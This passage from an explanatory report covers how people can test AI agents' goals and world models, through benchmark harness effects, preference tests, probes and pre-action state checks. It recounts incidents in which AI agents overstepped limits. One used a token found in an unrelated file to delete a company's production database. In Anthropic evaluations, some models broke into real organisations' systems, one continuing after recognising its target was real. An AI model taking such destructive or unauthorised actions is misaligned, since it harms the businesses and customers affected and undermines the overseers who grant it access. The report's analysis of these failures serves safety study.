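Part of the rise may come from practice at this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. There is no evidence that it trained on the test games. On a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. The same suspicion applies to every model released since the format became public.

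ARC Prize's *Results* lists even higher scores from November 2026, including 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The list gives one score per model and doesn't separate results by harness, so these figures aren't comparable with Astra's 62.7 percent. Smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on the older ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can find the rule behind a few fixed examples, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule from given examples but poor at finding one by exploring.

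### One model in two harnesses

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games, but the two harnesses let it see different amounts of its earlier work. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's methods of managing context. For Astra, these methods preserve its private reasoning from one action to the next and compress the conversation when it grows too long.

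| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The company noticed that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

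A model playing an unfamiliar game has to work out the rules, and what it learns exists only in the context that the harness passes back to it. A low score may mean that the model never found a rule, or that it found the rule but the harness didn't keep it in the context. Astra could score 99.9 percent with better record-keeping, so an inability to work out the games can't explain most of the 37 points it lost with the standard harness.

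The oddest scores in the table are consistent with the same conclusion. With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, and with only one score for each setting, it could have another cause.

Both the 99.9 percent and the 62.7 percent scores are valid. Choosing what to write down is a skill too, and ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage with the standard harness. ARC Prize reports the two harnesses' results separately because the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. Neither tests the model alone, because a model can't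 play a game without some harness to show it the grid.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still an enormous improvement, but more than a third of Astra's quoted score came from the change of harness.

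Testers must also decide which harness features are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC tests. He accepts general settings that any paying developer can use, but rules out a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". He finds this acceptable if the testers report the settings and the cost.

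Task2Quiz showed harness effects on a smaller scale. All three models that Liu and colleagues tried with add-on memory systems completed more tasks when given the full history instead. The researchers suspect that the systems' summaries lost details, such as which door was locked.

The manager should therefore test her agent in the harness she will actually use, over a session as long as a real one. Otherwise she won't notice if the harness drops what the agent learned about the folder earlier in the session. Even then, the test can't show what the folder will look like days later. The games in ARC-AGI-3 change only according to fixed rules, whereas her colleagues keep adding, renaming and linking to files while the agent works. However well the agent scored, it still has to look at the folder again before it moves anything.

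## Inferring goals and world models from choices and internal activity

Suppose the manager gives her agent a test folder and it deletes the reports. It may want them gone, or it may want to keep them safe but believe the folder is a copy. She could ask, but its answer might not match its behavior. She could also try to infer the reason from the agent's choices, although no single choice will be enough to tell.

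*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between an agent's goal, its environment's dynamics, and its policy, the rule that picks its action in each situation. A planner uses a goal and the dynamics to find a policy. An examiner who sees the policy and knows the dynamics can infer something about the goal, and one who knows the goal instead can infer something about the dynamics. The manager therefore has to hold either the agent's goal or its beliefs fixed while she tests the other.

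### A test made of choices between outcomes

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) control for the agent's beliefs by asking it to compare complete outcomes. They describe this as a kind of driver's test, with a few questions that any agent must answer correctly before people trust it with a task.

They represent what an agent wants by a reward function, which gives each state of the environment a score. The score is a weighted sum of features, meaning things an examiner can measure. To score an outcome, they add up the features of every state along the way, counting later ones for less. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the feature totals of two outcomes and w is the agent's list of weights, an agent that prefers A to B must have weights for which

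w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

Each preference rules out half of all possible weights. With two features, the weights are a point on a plane, and each preference places that point on one side of a line through the origin.

For the manager's folder, let the features be the number of old reports cleared out and the number lost for good. The manager gives 1 point for each report cleared and −10 for each report lost. The agent's weights on these two features are a and b. There are 14 old reports. Archiving them clears 14 and loses none, deleting them clears 14 and loses 14, and leaving them clears none and loses none. On some days the archive is out of service, so the agent can only delete the reports or leave them.

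By the manager's weights, archiving scores 14, leaving scores 0 and deleting scores −126. An agent ranks the three options as she does if it meets these conditions:

- It prefers archiving to leaving: 14a > 0, so a > 0.
- It prefers archiving to deleting: 14a > 14a + 14b, so b < 0.
- It prefers leaving to deleting: 0 > 14a + 14b, so a + b < 0.

If a is positive and a + b is negative, b must be negative, so the manager can drop the comparison between archiving and deleting. Brown and colleagues remove redundant comparisons in the same way. The table shows how four agents would answer the two remaining questions.

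| Agent's weights (cleared, lost) | Archive or leave? | Leave or delete? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −4 | Archive (42 against 0) | Leave (0 against −14) | Pass |
| 1, −0.5 | Archive (14 against 0) | Delete (7 against 0) | Fail |
| −1, −10 | Leave (0 against −14) | Leave (0 against −154) | Fail |
| 0, 0 | No preference | No preference | Fail |

The agent with weights of 1 and −0.5 is the most dangerous. On a normal day it archives the reports, because archiving scores 14 and deleting scores 7, so a manager watching it would see nothing wrong. It deletes them only when the archive is down. The agent with zero weights fails because it has no reason to prefer the right behaviour to any other. Brown and colleagues exclude such agents by requiring a strict preference.

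An agent passes if its choices are also best by the manager's standards, so the agent with weights of 3 and −4 passes even though its weights differ from hers. In Brown and colleagues' own example, an agent crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each square of water. Two comparisons are enough to certify any agent that meets their assumptions.

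### What the certificate assumes

The certificate covers only the choices the examiner had in mind. Suppose a faulty archive would lose one report out of a batch of five. By the manager's weights, using it scores 5 − 10 = −5, so the agent should leave the reports alone. The agent with weights of 3 and −4 scores it at 15 − 4 = 11 and uses the archive. To cover this case, the examiner would have to replace the question about leaving or deleting with one about the faulty archive. An agent that passes the revised test must have a > 0 and 5a + b < 0, which together guarantee that it also prefers leaving to deleting.

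Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments can be enough to certify an agent, within a small error, for every environment with the same states and rewards. This would be impractical for an office network, because the examiner would need to know what the agent would do in every state of both environments, and nobody could list all of the network's states.

The proof for the short test assumes that the agent's reward depends only on features the examiner knows about. If the reward also depends on speed, and archiving is quick in every test, the agent's answers won't reveal that dependence. The agent may then leave the reports in the folder when the archive is slow.

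The agent must also be rational, meaning that it always picks the option that scores highest by its own weights. An agent that chose at random would pass the two-question test one time in four. Brown and colleagues prove that, without assuming rationality, no finite number of observed actions can certify exact agreement. This is a version of the objection that many rules fit any finite set of results.

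If the manager describes two outcomes and asks the agent which is better, the proof depends on the answer being accurate. This is a further problem for an examiner who doesn't want to rely on what the agent says. The manager could instead let the agent choose in a test folder, but its choice would then depend on its beliefs again.

Finally, the manager must know her own weights, which few people could write down. For such cases, Brown and colleagues built a test from a person's preferences between pairs of simulated car journeys. When software simulated the person's preferences, the best tests classified agents with 100 percent accuracy, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 percent. People may answer less consistently than software, though a pilot is weak evidence of how large the difference usually is.

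### Recovering a world model from bets

Richens and colleagues instead hold the goal fixed. They prove that if an agent is competent enough at a wide enough range of goals, an examiner can recover the environment's dynamics from the agent's choices alone. The dynamics are the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal and picks its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of n sub-goals, where n is the goal's depth. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

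An agent is competent here if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 90 percent of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

To see how the procedure works, suppose that moving a report leaves a colleague's link to it working 80 percent of the time. The manager wants to recover this number from the agent's choices. She sets up a test area where the agent can put the report and link back after each move, then proceeds as follows:

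1. She chooses a number of tries, N. Here N is 10.
2. She gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can press "low" and then succeed if at most k of the 10 links survive, or press "high" and then succeed if more than k survive.
3. She records only which button it presses first.
4. She raises k by one and repeats the offer until the agent switches from "high" to "low".
5. She divides the value of k at the switch by N.

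| k | Chance that at most k links survive (%) | Chance that more than k survive (%) | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 88 | High |
| 7 | 32 | 68 | High |
| 8 | 62 | 38 | Low |

The agent switches at 8, so the estimate is 8/10, or 0.8. The published algorithm subtracts a half from k before dividing, which matters less as N grows. An examiner could recover the whole world model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

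A less competent agent might switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.9, the agent needs only a tenth of the best possible success rate, so it could switch anywhere between 6 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is never larger than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each try involves two sub-goals, moving the report and getting a particular result, and the first press adds one more. The depth is therefore 2N + 1, and the bound simplifies to √[P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))]. For the links, where P is 0.8, it gives these maximum errors:

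| Tries (goal depth) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (21) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 100 (201) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 (2,001) | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Goal length can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that fails often but still meets the δ = 0.9 standard on goals with 2,001 sub-goals must have a policy that captures the behaviour of links to within four percentage points.

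The bound allows much larger relative errors for rare events. Suppose one move in 100 corrupts a report. Even a perfect agent making 50 tries would bet that no reports will be corrupted, because that happens 61 percent of the time. The procedure would then estimate the risk as zero. So an agent can be competent at goals of this length without having learned about a risk that matters to the manager.

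Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's competence assumption, but the procedure still worked. However, the researchers had built each agent around an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model, but not that agents built in other ways contain one.

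The theorem recovers the true dynamics because an agent has to be right about them to be competent. To find false beliefs, a manager needs to know what the agent expects, even when it is wrong. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for this purpose, which assumes that the agent chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. If the agent expects 80 percent of links to survive but only 10 percent do, it still switches at 8. The manager can move a few test files herself, compare the results with the estimate, and discover the false belief before the agent breaks any real links.

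### Agents the theorem does not cover

The theorem doesn't cover myopic agents, which care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. If all actions had the same chance of leading to any given result, every choice would be equally good, whatever those chances were.

It also leaves out agents that can see only part of their environment, which includes most office agents. The manager's agent, for example, can't see which colleagues have saved a link on their own computers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that the conclusion holds for such agents too.

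The proof also assumes that the agent can return from any state it reaches, which is false once it has permanently deleted the only copy of a report. This makes the proof least applicable to the irreversible mistakes the manager most wants to prevent. It further assumes that the environment works the same way over time, which is false if colleagues keep changing how the folder works.

An agent that falls short of the competence standard may still have an accurate world model but plan badly. When the theorem applies, it establishes only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a world model to plan.

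### Taxi routes through an impossible city

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested models that looked competent but made strange mistakes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They used taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan to generate routes, wrote each route as a series of directions such as "north" and "east", and trained models to predict the next direction. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from the shortest routes, others from shortest routes with random variations, and others from random walks.

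The models chose a legal turn nearly 100 percent of the time and usually found the shortest route. The researchers thought next-step accuracy could be misleading and illustrated this with a version of Connect 4 played on a board 1,000 rows high. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

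They therefore designed two tests that use longer sequences:

- **Compression.** Two routes end at the same intersection. Any continuation the model accepts after one route should also be acceptable after the other.
- **Distinction.** Two routes end at different intersections. The model should recognise continuations that are possible from one and impossible from the other.

In the manager's office, renaming a report and then moving it leaves the same files as moving it and then renaming it. Under compression, the agent should expect the same next steps to be possible after either order. To test distinction, the manager could compare a folder after archiving with one after deletion. Both look equally tidy, and most next steps would work in either case, but the agent can restore a report only if it archived it.

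The taxi models did badly on these tests. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street maps implied by the models' routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

The models also often failed to reach their destinations when forced to detour. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later measured this effect by replacing each model's choice with the least likely legal turn 75 percent of the time, until the model had just enough moves left to reach its destination. The model trained on shortest routes never arrived. The one trained on varied routes arrived in 0.2 percent of rides, and the one trained on random walks arrived in 63.1 percent.

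In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried a different test, called an inductive bias probe. They give a trained model a few examples from a new task and look at how it extends the pattern. If the model has learned the underlying rules, it should treat two situations alike when they match in every way that matters, and differently when they don't.

One model learned to predict the positions of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. When researchers then trained it on a few gravitational forces, its predictions for the rest implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one part of the data to another. In the board game Othello, models tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by what was on the board. An office agent with the same bias might treat a live folder and a copy as the same because it can delete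 files from either.

### Whether the results conflict

Richens and colleagues prove that competent agents' policies contain a world model, while the taxi models seemed competent but appeared to have a very inaccurate map. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of competence.

Choosing a legal next turn takes only one step, and myopic agents can do such tasks perfectly without revealing anything about the environment's dynamics. Reaching a destination takes many turns, but the goal has only one part, "eventually get there", so its depth is 1, and the theorem's error bound is useless at that depth. For the bound to be useful, a taxi model would need to handle ordered goals, such as reaching one intersection, turning north and then returning, as well as choices between such goals.

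A driver with that ability would have to know the map exactly. A turn in Manhattan always leads to the same intersection, so P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. If the network meets the theorem's other conditions, the policy of any agent competent at goals deeper than 1 must determine every street correctly. The taxi models' failures suggest they didn't meet the competence condition. The planet model had no goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

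Poor navigation doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a poor map, because the theorem shows only that competence implies a world model, not the reverse. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) therefore changed the taxi test to use trips that needed no more long-range planning than the training routes. Beckmann and colleagues went further and looked for the map inside the model.

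### Reading and editing internal activity

Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict a known fact from those numbers. In an intervention, an examiner changes the numbers to represent a different fact and checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

Both methods became well known through Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without receiving the rules or seeing a board. Probes could read the position of the discs from its internal activity, and editing this internal board changed which moves the network predicted. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler way to read the same network's board. Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that the results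 depended on whether the probe described the discs by colour or by whose turn it was. A probe can therefore fail because the examiner describes the facts in terms the network doesn't use.

Beckmann and colleagues applied similar methods to the taxi model trained on random walks. To find how the model represented an intersection, they averaged its internal activity over many visits there and subtracted the average over all intersections. They then matched new activity to these patterns and correctly identified the taxi's location 99.7 percent of the time.

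They then tested whether the model used this information. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they edited the model's internal activity to represent a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. If the model relied on this representation, it should make the correct move from the new intersection. It did so in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when the edit used a random intersection's pattern and none when there was no edit.

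The researchers also found a representation of the direction to the destination, so internal activity can reveal something about a goal as well as the environment. When they set this "compass" to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it. After they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

If the map was good, something else must have caused the illegal turns. The model stored 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the correct intersection was weak, the model could mistake it for another. This happened most on long rides that were still far from their destination, and detours made such rides more common. Intersections with the same legal turns overlapped most, so confusing two of them often did no harm. That helps explain how the model could misidentify its location and still have a high next-step score.

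The compression test could also mislead. Beckmann and colleagues found that, in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the model placed both routes at the correct intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Strengthening the correct position signal raised success under detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. More than a quarter of rides still failed, so errors in tracking position explain only part of the problem. The model's tendency to wander, learned from random walks, may explain some of the rest.

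This corrects Vafa and colleagues' verdict for one of their models, but the verdict fits the others much better. In the models trained on shortest routes and on varied routes, the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7 and 17.1 percent of intersections, respectively. An examiner who saw only the high rate of legal turns, or only the failures under detours, couldn't have told which model had learned the map.

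### Information that a model contains but does not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activity, but the network may not use that information to choose actions. It may instead rely on something else that usually occurs alongside it. The robots in Jiang and colleagues' study represented the newly named object internally but still reached for the old one.

Beckmann and colleagues found that two methods with similar accuracy at reading the taxi's position differed widely in how reliably they could change the model's moves. An ordinary probe they trained identified the taxi's intersection 98.1 percent of the time, almost as often as their averaging method. But when they used the probe's patterns to edit the taxi's position, the model made the expected move in at most 59 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent for the averaging method.

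They could also recover each intersection's latitude and longitude very accurately from the model's representations. They acknowledge that they didn't show the model uses these coordinates to navigate. It might rely only on which streets connect to which.

Richens and colleagues note that when an examiner trains a probe with the right answers, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or spread across both. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network helps, because a probe that does equally well on both has found nothing the network learned. In Beckmann and colleagues' study, the coordinates were much harder to recover from an untrained network.

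Interventions are better evidence of use, but they also need controls. A large enough edit may change what a network does simply by disrupting it, so the comparison with random intersections matters. An edit may also work in the cases the examiner tried but fail in others.

Doing this for an office agent would be much harder. The examiner would need access to the model's internal activity, which users of a commercial model usually don't have. Beckmann and colleagues also knew the taxi's true position at every step, and their city followed fixed rules. To find out whether an agent believes a folder is live, the examiner would need many examples of live folders and copies, including some where the agent was wrong. If the agent's beliefs were correct in every example, the probe might learn to detect the folder's label in the agent's context rather than the belief itself. A better test would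 use a folder labelled "copy" and give the agent good evidence that it was live. The examiner could then edit the suspected belief from "live" to "copy" and see whether the agent became more willing to delete the files.

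## Checking the environment before and after acting

A state check is an observation that an agent makes before or after an action to test a belief about its environment. For example, the manager's agent can read the folder's settings to find out whether it is a copy. This is useful because the manager probably can't read her agent's internal activity, and she can't use a test from last month to learn what is in the folder today.

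### The cycle of state checks

An agent can build state checks into its work by following these steps for each action that matters:

1. List what must be true for the action to have the intended result.
2. Observe whether each item on the list is true.
3. Predict what the environment will look like afterwards.
4. Act, on as little as possible at first.
5. Observe the environment again.
6. Compare the result with the prediction.
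7. Continue if they match. If they don't, repair the damage or ask.

For the manager's request, the list might look like this:

| What must be true | How the agent can check | What it does if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| This is the folder the manager meant | Compare its contents with her request and look for other folders that fit | Ask her |
| The folder is live, not a copy | Read its settings and trace where its path leads | Look for the live folder |
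| The archive works, and the auditors can request files from it | Archive a test file and open it from there | Leave the reports alone and tell her |
| The 14 reports are from last year | Read the date inside each report, because copying a file can change its listed date | Correct the list |
| Nobody is editing those reports | List the open files | Wait |

The manager's company has six shared folders, so the agent needs to check where the path leads and whether that is the folder she meant. It can check the path itself, but only she knows which folder she had in mind. Often the agent can infer this from the contents, because only one of the six holds reports that auditors would want. If two folders fit, the agent can say what it found and ask her: "There are 17 reports in Finance and nine in Sales. Did you mean Finance?"

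The agent then writes down its prediction that the archive will contain 14 reports and the folder three, all with their contents unchanged. It copies one report, opens the archived version and only then removes the original, so a failed copy loses nothing. If that works, it moves the other 13 the same way. Writing the prediction down first makes an error harder to explain away. An agent that finds 16 reports at the end could easily decide that one was a duplicate if it hadn't already recorded that there should be 17.

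The rule for deciding when to ask a question also applies to checking state. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that the folder is a copy, and deleting live reports would be a loss of 100. Deleting without looking has an expected loss of 5, while reading the settings might have a loss of 0.1, so the agent should read them first. But as with questions, an agent that is completely sure won't check, so the harness should require a check before any irreversible action.

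### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what the public knows about its actions comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account that the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

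The agent was doing a routine task in staging, where developers test changes before making them in production, the live system. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this, it used a token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the production data and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds.

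PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Railway's chief executive said his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

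When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. It said it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments shared the volume. This reply is the main evidence that the agent held a false belief, but an agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what guided it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution for this reason. The explanation is plausible because the agent was working in staging, but the agent may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to.

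Other accounts disagree about what prompted the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, attributes it to a misinterpreted task. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent's task was to fix the credential mismatch. According to Java Companion's *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent misread a request to migrate a database as one to clear the environment.

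Each version suggests a different remedy. If the agent misread a request, having it restate the request might have exposed the mistake. In Crane's version, the agent came up with the deletion partway through the task, so a restatement at the start would not have revealed it. Crane's version deserves the most weight because he was there and the others seem to derive from him. Railway's Abdelwahab agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody told the agent to delete a database, although Railway may have learned this from Crane.

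### The false belief and the missing safeguards

Several things had to go wrong for one guess to stop a business:

| What went wrong | What could have prevented or limited the damage |
|---|---|
| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | Looking up what the volume held and which environments used it |
| The token gave access to everything in the account | A token limited to staging |
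| Railway's system deleted the volume immediately | A delay, or confirmation by a person |
| The volume's backups disappeared with it | Backups that the same command couldn't reach |

Of these causes, only the agent's assumption was a failure to understand the environment. The token, the immediate deletion and the backups would have been just as dangerous if a tired employee had made the same guess. Either better safeguards or a correct belief would have saved the data that Friday. But with only the safeguards fixed, the agent could have made the same assumption somewhere less well protected, and the next mistaken agent or employee would have faced the same weak safeguards if only the belief had been corrected.

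Crane complained that customers couldn't restrict Railway's tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab says they could limit a token to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process didn't make this option obvious. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that had no delay. Railway has since added a delay there. Both men had a company's reputation to defend, but they agree that the token allowed far more than its job required.

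Crane also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Like any approval prompt, the message would need to describe the data that could be lost, because a volume's identification number would have meant little to him.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes a similar loss on 28 July 2026. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database management tool, that wiped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. This account also relies on the developer's own Reddit post.

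Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with users and reviews. A few minutes after the command, Claude stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The check detected the loss, but the data could be restored only from backups and other surviving copies.

According to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article on Prisma's own blog, the cause was a feature of older versions of Prisma. To plan a change, these versions wipe a disposable "shadow" database without asking, then replay all earlier changes in it. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but with some hosting companies the user has to supply its address, and Claude supplied the address of the live database.

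Antipov concludes that Claude mistook the live database for a temporary one, which would be a false belief about the environment's state. But Claude may instead have known the database was live and not realised that Prisma would wipe it, which would be a false belief about the environment's dynamics. Checking the database's contents would have corrected the first belief, and reading Prisma's documentation would have corrected the second.

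Claude's command, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison. Cursor's agent at least knew that it was deleting something, whereas Claude may not have known that its command was destructive. In that case, a rule such as "check before you delete" wouldn't have prompted a check.

Madden blames such losses on tools rather than agents, and describes how Prisma 8 builds state checks into the tool. A marker in each database records the version of its structure. Each planned change specifies the version it starts from, and Prisma runs the change only if the database is at that version. Prisma also checks the database before and after each operation. For example, to add a phone number column to a table of users, Prisma confirms that the column doesn't exist, adds it, and confirms that it now does. If the last check fails, Prisma leaves the database as it was before the change.

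This is close to the cycle above, with the advantage that the agent can't forget a step while it uses the tool. But Madden is promoting his company's product, and he acknowledges that an agent with the database's credentials can bypass it. The marker also identifies a version rather than a particular database, so a test database and a live one with the same structure, the two an agent is most likely to confuse, would presumably both pass.

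Like the 290 reports of damaged files, these cases can't show how often agents make such mistakes.

### Failure detection in robots and cars

A robot has to make the same checks from camera images and other sensor readings, which are harder to interpret than a list of files. In *Code-as-Monitor* (2025), by Enshen Zhou and colleagues, a model that handles both images and text writes small programs to check task conditions such as "the tray stays level", and the robot's software runs them as the robot moves. The system can then react to a cup that has fallen or correct a tray that has begun to tilt.

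The researchers tested the monitor in three simulators and on real robots. Under severe disturbances, they report a success rate 28.7 percent higher than that of the methods they compared it with, and tasks took 31.8 percent less time. These results measure how much the monitor helps, but not how many failures it misses or how often it raises a false alarm. As with clarifying questions, even a low rate of false alarms can make most interruptions needless if the robot seldom fails. The robot also won't check any condition that the model leaves off its list.

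A vehicle that misjudges a collision it has just had can cause further harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies, and the engineering consultancy Exponent did a technical analysis. Cruise published the report in January 2024. The investigators found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side impact. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout, but the software didn't classify or track them correctly. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update the software that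 controls how they respond to a collision.

The taxi observed the result of the collision, as the cycle requires, but misinterpreted it and acted on the error. A repair is also an action and needs its own checks, and an agent attempts it just after something has happened that it may not understand. Abdelwahab observes that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and may make things worse. Stopping has risks too, since a stationary taxi can block a fire engine, but a vehicle that can't explain an impact should find out what it hit before it moves.

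### Checks that share the original assumption

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to carry out 11 repairs on copies of his files and leave the live files alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* is based on his Reddit post, which has since disappeared. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last was to replace an old test folder that contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a different location, and these led to the developer's live files.

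The agent had anticipated a similar problem. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, it wrote its own script to remove the old folder and designed it not to follow symbolic links, another kind of pointer. Junctions work differently, so the script followed them. In 103 seconds, it deleted the 7,332 files the agent meant to remove and 48,218 live files.

The safeguard failed because, like the deletion, it assumed that symbolic links were the only pointers to worry about. A dry run might not have helped. If the agent had used the script to count the files in advance, it would have predicted 55,550 deletions, and the count afterwards would have matched. A second program that recognised junctions would have counted 7,332, and the difference would have exposed the error.

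How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors and fail independently, only 1 percent of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors because they rely on the same assumption, 10 percent still get through. An agent that believes a folder is a copy because its name includes "copy" learns nothing by reading the name again. It should look for evidence that would exist only if the folder were not a copy, such as a colleague's edit from this morning.

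Independent checks need a second method, which takes time to build and run. Alternatively, the agent can run the cleanup from an account that can't change live files, so it can't damage them by acting on a false belief. But somebody has to set up and maintain that account, and it won't work for a task that requires changing live files, such as the manager's.

The people instructing an agent can also give it a false assumption about its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic reported that the models had mostly believed these systems were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target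 was real but continued. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

A later assessment by Anthropic withdrew the strong claims about what the models believed, because those claims were based on the models' own statements. It found that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The research model had tested at length whether the internet was real, and at first decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

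More checks won't help an agent that can explain away any result. Deciding beforehand which results would disprove the assumption makes them harder to explain away, but causes some false alarms when a simulation is very realistic. The people who set up the environment should also check what they tell the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence and needed, among other things, a way to verify that its test environments were sealed.

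### Tools that report success wrongly

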